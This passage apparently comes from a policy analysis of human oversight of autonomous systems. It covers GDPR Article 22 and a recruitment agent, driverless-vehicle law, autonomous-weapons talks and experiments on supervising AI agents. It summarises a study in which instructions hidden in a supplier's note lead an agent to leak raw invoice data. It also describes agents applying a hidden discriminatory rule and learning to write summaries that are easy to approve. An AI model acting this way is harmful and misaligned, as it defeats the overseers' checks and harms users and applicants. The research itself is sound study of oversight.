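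That change would matter a great deal to the employer, who could currently struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a contract. Reading all 400 applications at two minutes each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. One person could do that in two days, so the company doesn't obviously need a machine to do the job alone. Under the proposed text, automation could still count as necessary even if a person could have read the applications.

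### The 320 rejections under Article 22

The result for the applicants depends on what the employee does with the agent's proposals.

*The agent sends all 320 rejections and nobody looks at them.* These are solely automated decisions with a significant effect, so the employer needs an exception. The exception for necessity is doubtful with 400 applications, though the EU regulators' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands might need automatic sifting. The exception for consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who has to tick a box to be considered has little real choice.

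*The employee releases all 320 with one click.* On the Amsterdam court's approach, this is a symbolic act and changes nothing.

*The employee rereads 30 and lets the agent send the rest.* The other 290 decisions remain solely automated. Checking a sample may be a sensible way to supervise a system under the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR protects each applicant separately, so reviewing some applications does not protect the people whose applications nobody opened.

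*The employee reads every application and can invite anyone.* This probably counts as meaningful involvement, as long as the employee looks at the application itself and not just the agent's score.

The law favours the last arrangement, yet it can leave an applicant with fewer rights. Once a person has made the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses its rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. The applicant also loses the special right to an explanation of the automated logic, unless a court treats the agent's ranking as a decision in itself. If the employee thinks that two years out of work is a good reason to reject someone, the human decision leaves the applicant no better off. Discrimination law may still help, but it requires a separate claim, which is harder to prove without the explanation.

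Where an exception under Article 22 applies, the employer can therefore lawfully either have a person genuinely review each rejection before it is issued, or automate the rejection, explain it and let the applicant appeal to a person. Because this agent has a hidden rule about career gaps, applicants might do better with the second option.

### What the agent may still do alone

Whether Article 22 applies depends on what happens to a person, not on how autonomous the software is. A spreadsheet formula that rejects every job applicant with a career gap can breach it, but a coding agent that works unsupervised for a week and deletes a company's database doesn't, because it hasn't made a decision about a person.

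Most of what the employer's agent does also falls outside this right. It can choose suppliers, order software and pay invoices without a human decision. Booking an interview concerns a person but hardly affects them enough for the right to apply.

The right doesn't protect suppliers that are companies, but it might protect a self-employed one. If the agent flags a freelance translator for inflating invoices, stops paying the translator and blocks them from future work, that would closely resemble what Uber's software did to drivers, and the translator could ask for a human decision. The employer may not have noticed that the half of its agent that handles accounts could make such decisions.

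## Human control of vehicles and weapons

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about people, so it does little to restrict self-driving cars. A 1968 road traffic treaty went further by requiring every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it, and governments amended the treaty before most of them allowed driverless vehicles. Diplomats have tried for more than a decade to agree on a similar rule for weapons, so far without success.

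### A driver at all times

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic keeps countries' traffic rules broadly consistent so that people can drive abroad. Article 8 required every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it "at all times". The control requirement also covers people guiding animals, so it can't have been written with software in mind.

The clause caused difficulties long before anyone could sell a driverless car. When a car brakes by itself before its driver reacts, the driver is arguably not in control. In 2013, OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed new wording because the clause had raised doubts about driver assistance systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). A 2014 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014), dealt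 with systems that control a vehicle "in place of the driver".

The resulting amendment took effect on 23 March 2016. It allowed vehicles to take over driving tasks if the technology met UN vehicle regulations or the driver could override it or switch it off (International Diplomat, *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*). The treaty therefore did not require an off switch in a system that met the UN regulations. But the vehicle still needed a driver, which ruled out driverless taxis.

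In 2020, Russia, Switzerland and six EU countries proposed a further article, 34bis, to provide more legal certainty as vehicles became more automated (United Nations (2020)). The treaty still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but countries have agreed to treat certain software as meeting that requirement, which a UK government memorandum (2021) describes as "deeming" it to be satisfied. The software must exercise "dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis" (Tractatenblad (2021)).

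Article 34bis entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. The vehicle must comply with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how it operates. The article applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Amendements à la Convention* (2022). A shuttle's German approval therefore doesn't carry over to Switzerland.

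How firmly the old clause bound anyone is debatable. The UK government considered the Convention flexible enough already and saw the 2022 change as a clarification. Germany passed its own law on driverless vehicles a year before Article 34bis took effect. The first large robotaxi services started in the United States, which never joined the 1968 treaty, but American companies had also invested the most in the technology.

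Still, carmakers and governments treated the clause as an obstacle and went through two rounds of treaty amendments to remove it. Nobody has needed to amend a treaty to get around a requirement that AI be "human-centric". The clause forced governments to decide openly to stop requiring a human at the wheel, and under what conditions.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Under the German law, in force since July 2021, a driverless vehicle has a "technical supervisor" in place of a driver. This is a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a parked lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid line:

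1. The shuttle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops, proposes to cross the line and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal.
2. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it looks safe.
3. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre by itself. The supervisor doesn't steer.
4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the shuttle must refuse and bring itself to a safe stop.

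The last step reverses the usual override, because the machine overrules a person who makes a dangerous choice. This works because stopping is usually safe for a road vehicle. It is less clear where an accounts agent could safely stop when it is halfway through a month's invoices.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, which saves a great deal of labour, but the vehicle has to detect when it needs help. A shuttle that mistakes a flooded road for a wet one will not request help. The employer's recruitment agent has the same weakness if it refers only uncertain cases to the employee, because it doesn't treat cases decided by its rule on career gaps as uncertain.

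German law sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. American companies have disclosed some figures on remote assistance, a comparable job. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Cruise, a former competitor, told CNBC in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant could in theory serve 33 cars, provided no two ever needed help at once.

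Such ratios are possible only because most of the safety work happens before the vehicle goes into service. In Germany, the federal motor transport authority must approve the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it will operate. The vehicle's owner must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

International rules are moving the same way. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driverless system is safe enough. Unlike the European Commission's 2019 rule on testing lightly supervised systems, the regulation requires an authority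 to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

### What makes human control "meaningful"

The usual phrase in debates about weapons is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularized in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases in which a person presses a button without knowing what it will do, but it doesn't specify what the person needs beyond that knowledge.

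The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control their actions if they act from a capacity of their own that responds to reasons. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A shuttle that slows down near a playground because children may run out meets this condition there, even if nobody is supervising it at the time.
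- *Tracing:* the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, physical closeness to the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. The employee who approves all 320 rejections with one click is as close to the decision as anyone could be. But if neither the employee nor anyone at the software company knows about the rule on career gaps, tracing fails. Tracking also fails if there were good reasons to interview some of those applicants and the agent couldn't respond to those reasons.

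Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account suits autonomous systems better than requiring human approval of every step, because it lets people exercise control through design. However, it is much harder to turn into law. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but testing whether a system tracks the relevant reasons would require a list of those reasons, and people disagree about them. For example, a commander may see a military advantage where a nearby resident sees an unacceptable risk. The account requires moral reasons, not just whatever the operator wants, which excludes the worst answers but still leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

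### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense chose different wording. Its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Judgment can come much earlier than control. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of coast, concludes that only enemy warships will enter it that night, and activates a weapon that attacks any ship matching a certain profile. The commander has exercised judgment, but may have no control over what happens if a hospital ship with a similar profile arrives later. Whether the level of judgment was "appropriate" depends on what the commander could have known beforehand, and the directive sets no minimum.

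Besides this formula, the directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. It also requires realistic testing. These checks are stronger than those most employers have for their agents, but the department enforces them on itself. It can exempt whole categories of weapon, waive the review in an urgent military need, or rewrite the policy.

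### Two words change places in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts negotiated possible elements of an agreement but did not settle whether it would be binding.

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". The description still covers a weapon if a person has set the parameters of the target. According to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), people who use such weapons probably won't know who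 or what the weapons will strike.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- the users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human;
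- someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself;
- the weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these restrict what the machine may do and require little continuous human attention. They resemble the limits on an office agent's permissions in Singapore's framework. Setting a maximum number of attacks is similar to the way an employer might set a maximum payment for an office agent.

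In the group's final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" no longer describes "control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, strongly recommended applying "human" to both terms.

The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why several governments preferred the new word order. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control while a weapon operates. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Greece had preferred the original but accepted the new wording because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise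 the control.

Singapore objected to a separate proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for air defence but much weaker for a weapon that circles for six hours looking for a target, since its operator would have time to reconsider.

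The ICRC took a position between the two sides, arguing that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. On this view, an air-defence gun that fires without approval can be lawful if its users confine it to a place and time in which it will hit only missiles. The ICRC wanted all the listed measures to be a minimum. Bangladesh's delegate warned that wording such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional, and Canada's delegate indeed said that the measures were not cumulative obligations.

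The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Omitting traceability matters for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, because it is hard to trace an attack to a responsible person without a reliable record of what the weapon did.

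The chair had also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In a United Nations transcript of the same week, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Many of the documents on human control share this problem. The chair left the matter to possible future negotiations.

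Before the adoption, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and don't require constant direct control, according to a further United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia held that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A government can accept human control on those terms without changing anything about its weapons.

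The full conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until it has been drafted.

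Press accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. JURIST names the United States and Russia among the opponents, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that one opponent was enough to block them under the consensus rule.

### The school in Minab

The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without a human decision. Many armed forces already use AI to find and propose targets for people to approve. These systems fall outside the experts' definition if a person decides on each attack, and they appear to comply with UNESCO's rule that people should not, in general, cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

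The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has tested the idea that a final human decision is enough. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

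Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

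Without those findings, nobody outside the US government can establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or displayed old information that would have misled people using paper maps just as badly. Both could be true, because software can spread an outdated record faster than anyone can correct it.

The campaign's pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds. Twenty review teams sharing the work evenly and never resting would each have had about 29 minutes per target. That could be plenty for a radar station that analysts had studied for years, but far too little to discover that a building had changed its use. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

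If a person did approve the strike, as Amodei's general account of the system implies, the approval did not protect the children, whatever part the software played. A reviewer given the same outdated record as the machine will tend to reach the same conclusion, even without automation bias. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the strike might meet the tracing condition, since an officer's name is presumably on the order, but it failed the tracking condition because nothing in the process responded to the fact that the building was a school.

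The case doesn't show that human approval is useless. Reviewers may have rejected other proposals that would have killed civilians, and those rejections wouldn't make the news. Judging by press accounts, current information and someone with the power to act on the warnings would have helped in Minab, but a rule that a human must make the final decision doesn't guarantee either.

### Why the rule held on the road

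One reason is that the road treaty already required a driver, while weapons law doesn't expressly require a human to approve each attack. Anyone who wanted driverless vehicles therefore had to get the treaty changed, but those who want a human approval requirement for weapons have to persuade everyone else to add one.

The procedures widen this difference. An amendment to the Vienna Convention passes unless at least a third of its members object within a year, and it takes effect six months later. The UN circulated Article 34bis on 14 January 2021, and it entered into force exactly 18 months later. Members therefore did not have to actively approve the relaxation of the vehicle rule, whereas a single objection in Geneva can block a rule on weapons.

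Road vehicles also need a license to go on the road, issued by a public authority that doesn't sell or operate them and can later withdraw it. Weapons are reviewed too, but usually by the government that wants them. In its September statement, Turkey said it understood that each state would conduct its legal reviews according to its own obligations.

The operator of a vehicle is also easier to hold to account than the operator of a weapon. German law gives separate duties to the vehicle's owner, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer, and compulsory insurance pays the victims. An army can usually identify who ordered an attack because it has a chain of command, but the victims' families can't demand the records, and a foreign court will seldom get them. Panama's delegate argued in September that human control is needed partly to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.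 Human control serves that purpose only if someone outside the chain of command can find out what happened.

Visible harm by itself seems to matter less than whether a regulator already has the power to impose a restriction. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the United States. The deaths in Minab were far worse and known worldwide, but no authority independent of the US government had a permit it could suspend.

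Two fields are too few to separate these causes, and military competition is another. A country that gives up autonomous weapons may fear losing a war to one that keeps them, while delaying robotaxis only loses it some business. Even with a perfect licensing system, governments would therefore have stronger reasons to exempt themselves for weapons than for vehicles.

The employer's recruitment agent resembles the weapon in some ways. Its operator is easy to identify, but the harm is hard to see, and under the AI Act the software company will generally check its own product before selling it. The employer can set the agent to work on 400 applications without permission from any public authority, whereas to run a driverless shuttle between two offices in Germany, it would need an approved vehicle, an approved operating area and a technical supervisor before the first journey.

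## Whether a person can supervise an autonomous agent

Without a public authority to approve the recruitment agent in advance, the applicants depend largely on the employee who supervises it. Many researchers doubt that anyone can do that job properly. Their argument has three premises:

- People defer to machines, even when the machines are wrong.
- An agent acts too fast and too often for anyone to review everything it does.
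- People who rely on an agent for a long time lose the skill they would need to review its work.

If all three are true, an employer can appoint a supervisor who sits in front of the screen all day and controls nothing.

The argument predates today's agents. In a 2022 review of policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also thought the policies helped legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials could point to the human in charge.

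### Do people defer to machines?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can mean either acting on a machine's wrong advice or overlooking problems the machine fails to flag.

The large experiment closest to the running example comes from the EU's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

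About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely the professionals followed the AI's advice. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and professionals using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

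But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

This complicates the first premise but does little to support the case for oversight. The professionals often ignored the system, yet its bias still influenced their decisions. The centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore calls for measures beyond human checks. The experiment is limited because participants saw only six facts about each applicant and no agent acted on its own.

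Other studies find that how much people defer to AI depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer could easily create this problem by accident, for instance by letting the employee confirm a rejection with one click but asking for a written reason to reverse it.

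*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It counts a case as automation bias only if the person first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. Less than 10% of cases in each group met this definition. Even time pressure has had mixed effects in the literature reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, although one would expect it to make people more deferential.

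Recruiters can also improve on AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared lists of candidates drawn up by people, by AI and by both together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and lists became fairer when people deliberated more, which the employee with 320 rejections to check has little time to do.

### Mistakes that look like good work

Checking work that an agent has already finished is a different task from choosing between two applicants. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this task with 36 programmers, who each completed six short jobs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two jobs. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the checks missed. The researchers had told all the programmers that the checks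 covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A supervisor's assurance that everything is in order is therefore weak evidence.

The agent's rule on career gaps is a hidden error of this kind. The rejection email goes out, the software reports success, and no check fails.

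Seeing a visible failure made programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next job, and in 1 of 11 when a job with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the jobs differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Ten hours or one

The second premise, about speed and volume, can be partly checked with arithmetic. Reviewing the 320 rejections takes 10 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each, or 64 minutes at 12 seconds each. The faster review leaves time to read little more than the applicant's last job and the agent's stated reason.

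Suppose that 16 of the 320 rejections are wrong and that the hurried employee catches 30% of them. About five of those applicants then get an interview, and about 11 remain wrongly rejected. Both figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured this agent's error rate or its supervisor's catch rate. Experiments on other kinds of review suggest what a realistic catch rate might be.

In the largest study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the employee tires in the same way, they will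 review the 300th applicant much less reliably than the tenth.

This result should be read with caution because the testers worked in a practice environment, where a ruined file would not have mattered to them, and because Anthropic published it to promote an automated replacement for human approval. But these reasons probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate.

Better information helps people supervise an agent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. One scenario resembles the accounts work of the employer's agent. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file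 to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request breaks the rule only because the agent copied the raw rows several steps earlier.

Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when shown a conventional approval prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when shown a short statement of what the action would do, linked to the relevant steps. The difference between the statement and the log may be due to chance, but the statement's improvement over the conventional prompt is large.

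Here is what those catch rates would mean for the 16 wrong rejections if they carried over to recruitment, which is a big if:

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Wrong rejections that stand |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Testers and dangerous commands (Anthropic) | About 14 |
| 30% | Illustration | About 11 |
| 39% | Programmers and hidden errors (Dissanayake and colleagues) | About 10 |
| 45% | Volunteers with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | About 9 |
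| 76% | Volunteers with a statement of consequences (Hossain and colleagues) | About 4 |

The statement of consequences produced the best result, but volunteers typically spent 33 seconds on each decision with it, compared with 16 with the plain prompt. At that rate, the employee would need almost three hours to review the 320 rejections. Volunteers also refused 14% of the legitimate requests. An employee who doubted the same share of the 304 correct rejections would send another 43 unsuitable applicants to interview.

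Even with more time per application, a supervisor could still miss some violations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot catch violations that consist of a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the data. The career-gap rule, too, is visible only in the pattern across applications.

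### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show this.

If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a careful user refuses exactly those 30, while a careless user who refuses 30 at random stops only about one bad request on average. Both users approve 97% of requests. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the agent is good and the user attentive, but it could equally mean that the user has stopped paying attention.

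Other evidence helps to separate the two. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they clearly can disagree with it when something seems worth reading. They may also reject plans as a matter of taste, though, and few people have strong preferences about a routine file command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns designers not to read repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

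Many people also stop answering an agent's permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command without explaining its effect. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it can't be used to estimate how often the same settings caused no trouble.

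Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests a more favourable reading. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is roughly a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

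That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. A user who has switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also looked at almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, which are the ones people would most want supervised. Claude made these classifications from records that often leave out what a customer's staff do afterwards. A person can also be involved without being attentive, as were the testers who approved the dangerous commands.

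### Does supervising wear out the supervisor?

The third premise goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

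Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that begins when a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version of the agent on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and the next supervisor looks even less closely. This can happen without bad intent from anyone, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it in a working system.

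Their evidence that skills decay is suggestive. They cite developers who find it hard to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they call initial evidence. Writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly argues that pathologists may get worse at recognizing abnormal cells once software reads most of the slides. It bases this on how people learn and has no data on pathologists who have lost the skill.

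The experiment with programmers supports half of the premise, that skill matters. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. But Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that people who often delegated work to agents did worse than those who seldom did. A single session can't rule out a slow decline, and frequent users may have started out more skilled.

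Optimists reply that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. That difference makes supervising an agent harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

Recruitment may be a bad place to learn it, though, because the employee never finds out how the 320 rejected applicants would have done in the job. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of a similar lack of feedback. Without feedback, even a diligent reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years.

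### How much of the argument survives

The second premise has the best support, at least for routine actions that a person approves one at a time. The first is true of some people in some tasks, and the third is still mostly a reasonable fear. Together they make a strong case against relying on an employee who approves hundreds of rejections in an hour.

That employee still helps, because five applicants get an interview they would have missed if nobody had looked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents performed better with human help than alone. The agents in those studies were weaker than today's, so the benefit may have shrunk. Green's older worry probably matters more here. An employer who counts on the supervisor may skip the tests that would have found the career-gap rule before the agent rejected anyone.

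### Review fewer actions

One reply is to save the supervisor's attention for actions that are serious or hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed every irreversible action would look at eight actions in a thousand and could spend several minutes on each.

The recruitment agent benefits less than a coding agent would. Anthropic lists emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the recruitment agent mainly sends email. Rejections also become harder to reverse over time. If all 320 count as serious, the supervisor again has more than ten hours of reading.

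The agent's accounts work is easier to supervise. Most invoices come from known suppliers for familiar amounts, so the employee could review only those with new suppliers, changed bank details or large sums. Somebody would still have to watch for many small payments that add up to a large one.

### Decide beforehand

Another reply moves the supervisor's work to before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, but only reviewing monthly patterns would be too late to prevent a breach of confidence.

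They propose that the leader write a "normative agenda", a set of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within it. Afterwards the leader reads the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the agenda. For the recruitment agent, it might look like this:

- Never mark an applicant down for time out of work.
- Refer anyone who meets every listed requirement to a person before rejecting them.
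- Stop if the rejection rate rises above 85%.
- Each week, compare the results of applicants with and without career gaps.

The weekly comparison is the most valuable item because it can reveal a pattern, but it works only if somebody has thought of career gaps. Baum and colleagues accept that people can specify the agenda badly and that inspection can fail, and they hold the person who set the agenda morally answerable for the outcome even without fault. That gives the manager a reason to write the agenda carefully, though moral answerability is much weaker than a fine.

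The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a much simpler version with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

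People who set rules for the agent blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, while people who reviewed every action blocked about 60%. The main reason is that the people setting rules avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

The result counts against the view that setting limits beforehand is enough. It doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, who combine limits with later inspection, and the few rules that said "never" blocked every action they covered. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which is unlikely to do serious harm. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random.

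A manager who writes rules for an employer's agent has more at stake than a volunteer in an 11-minute study, but is also tempted to write "Ask me", because it feels responsible without committing the manager to anything. Singapore's checkpoints name the steps that need approval, but the manager can still avoid committing to anything by making every difficult step a checkpoint.

### Time, practice and the power to refuse

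Mitchell and colleagues go into much more detail than the AI Act about what overseers need, and put half of the burden on the companies that build agents. Some of their proposals have indirect support from the experiments:

| Proposal | In the running example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit before seeing the advice | The employee judges an application, then sees the agent's ranking | Older research on decision aids; users may dislike it |
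| Plant known errors | The employer hides suitable applicants among the rejections | Measures the catch rate directly |
| Breaks and rotation | Nobody reviews for more than an hour at a time | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on (Anthropic) |
| Practice without the agent | The employee screens one vacancy a month alone | Skilled programmers caught more (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
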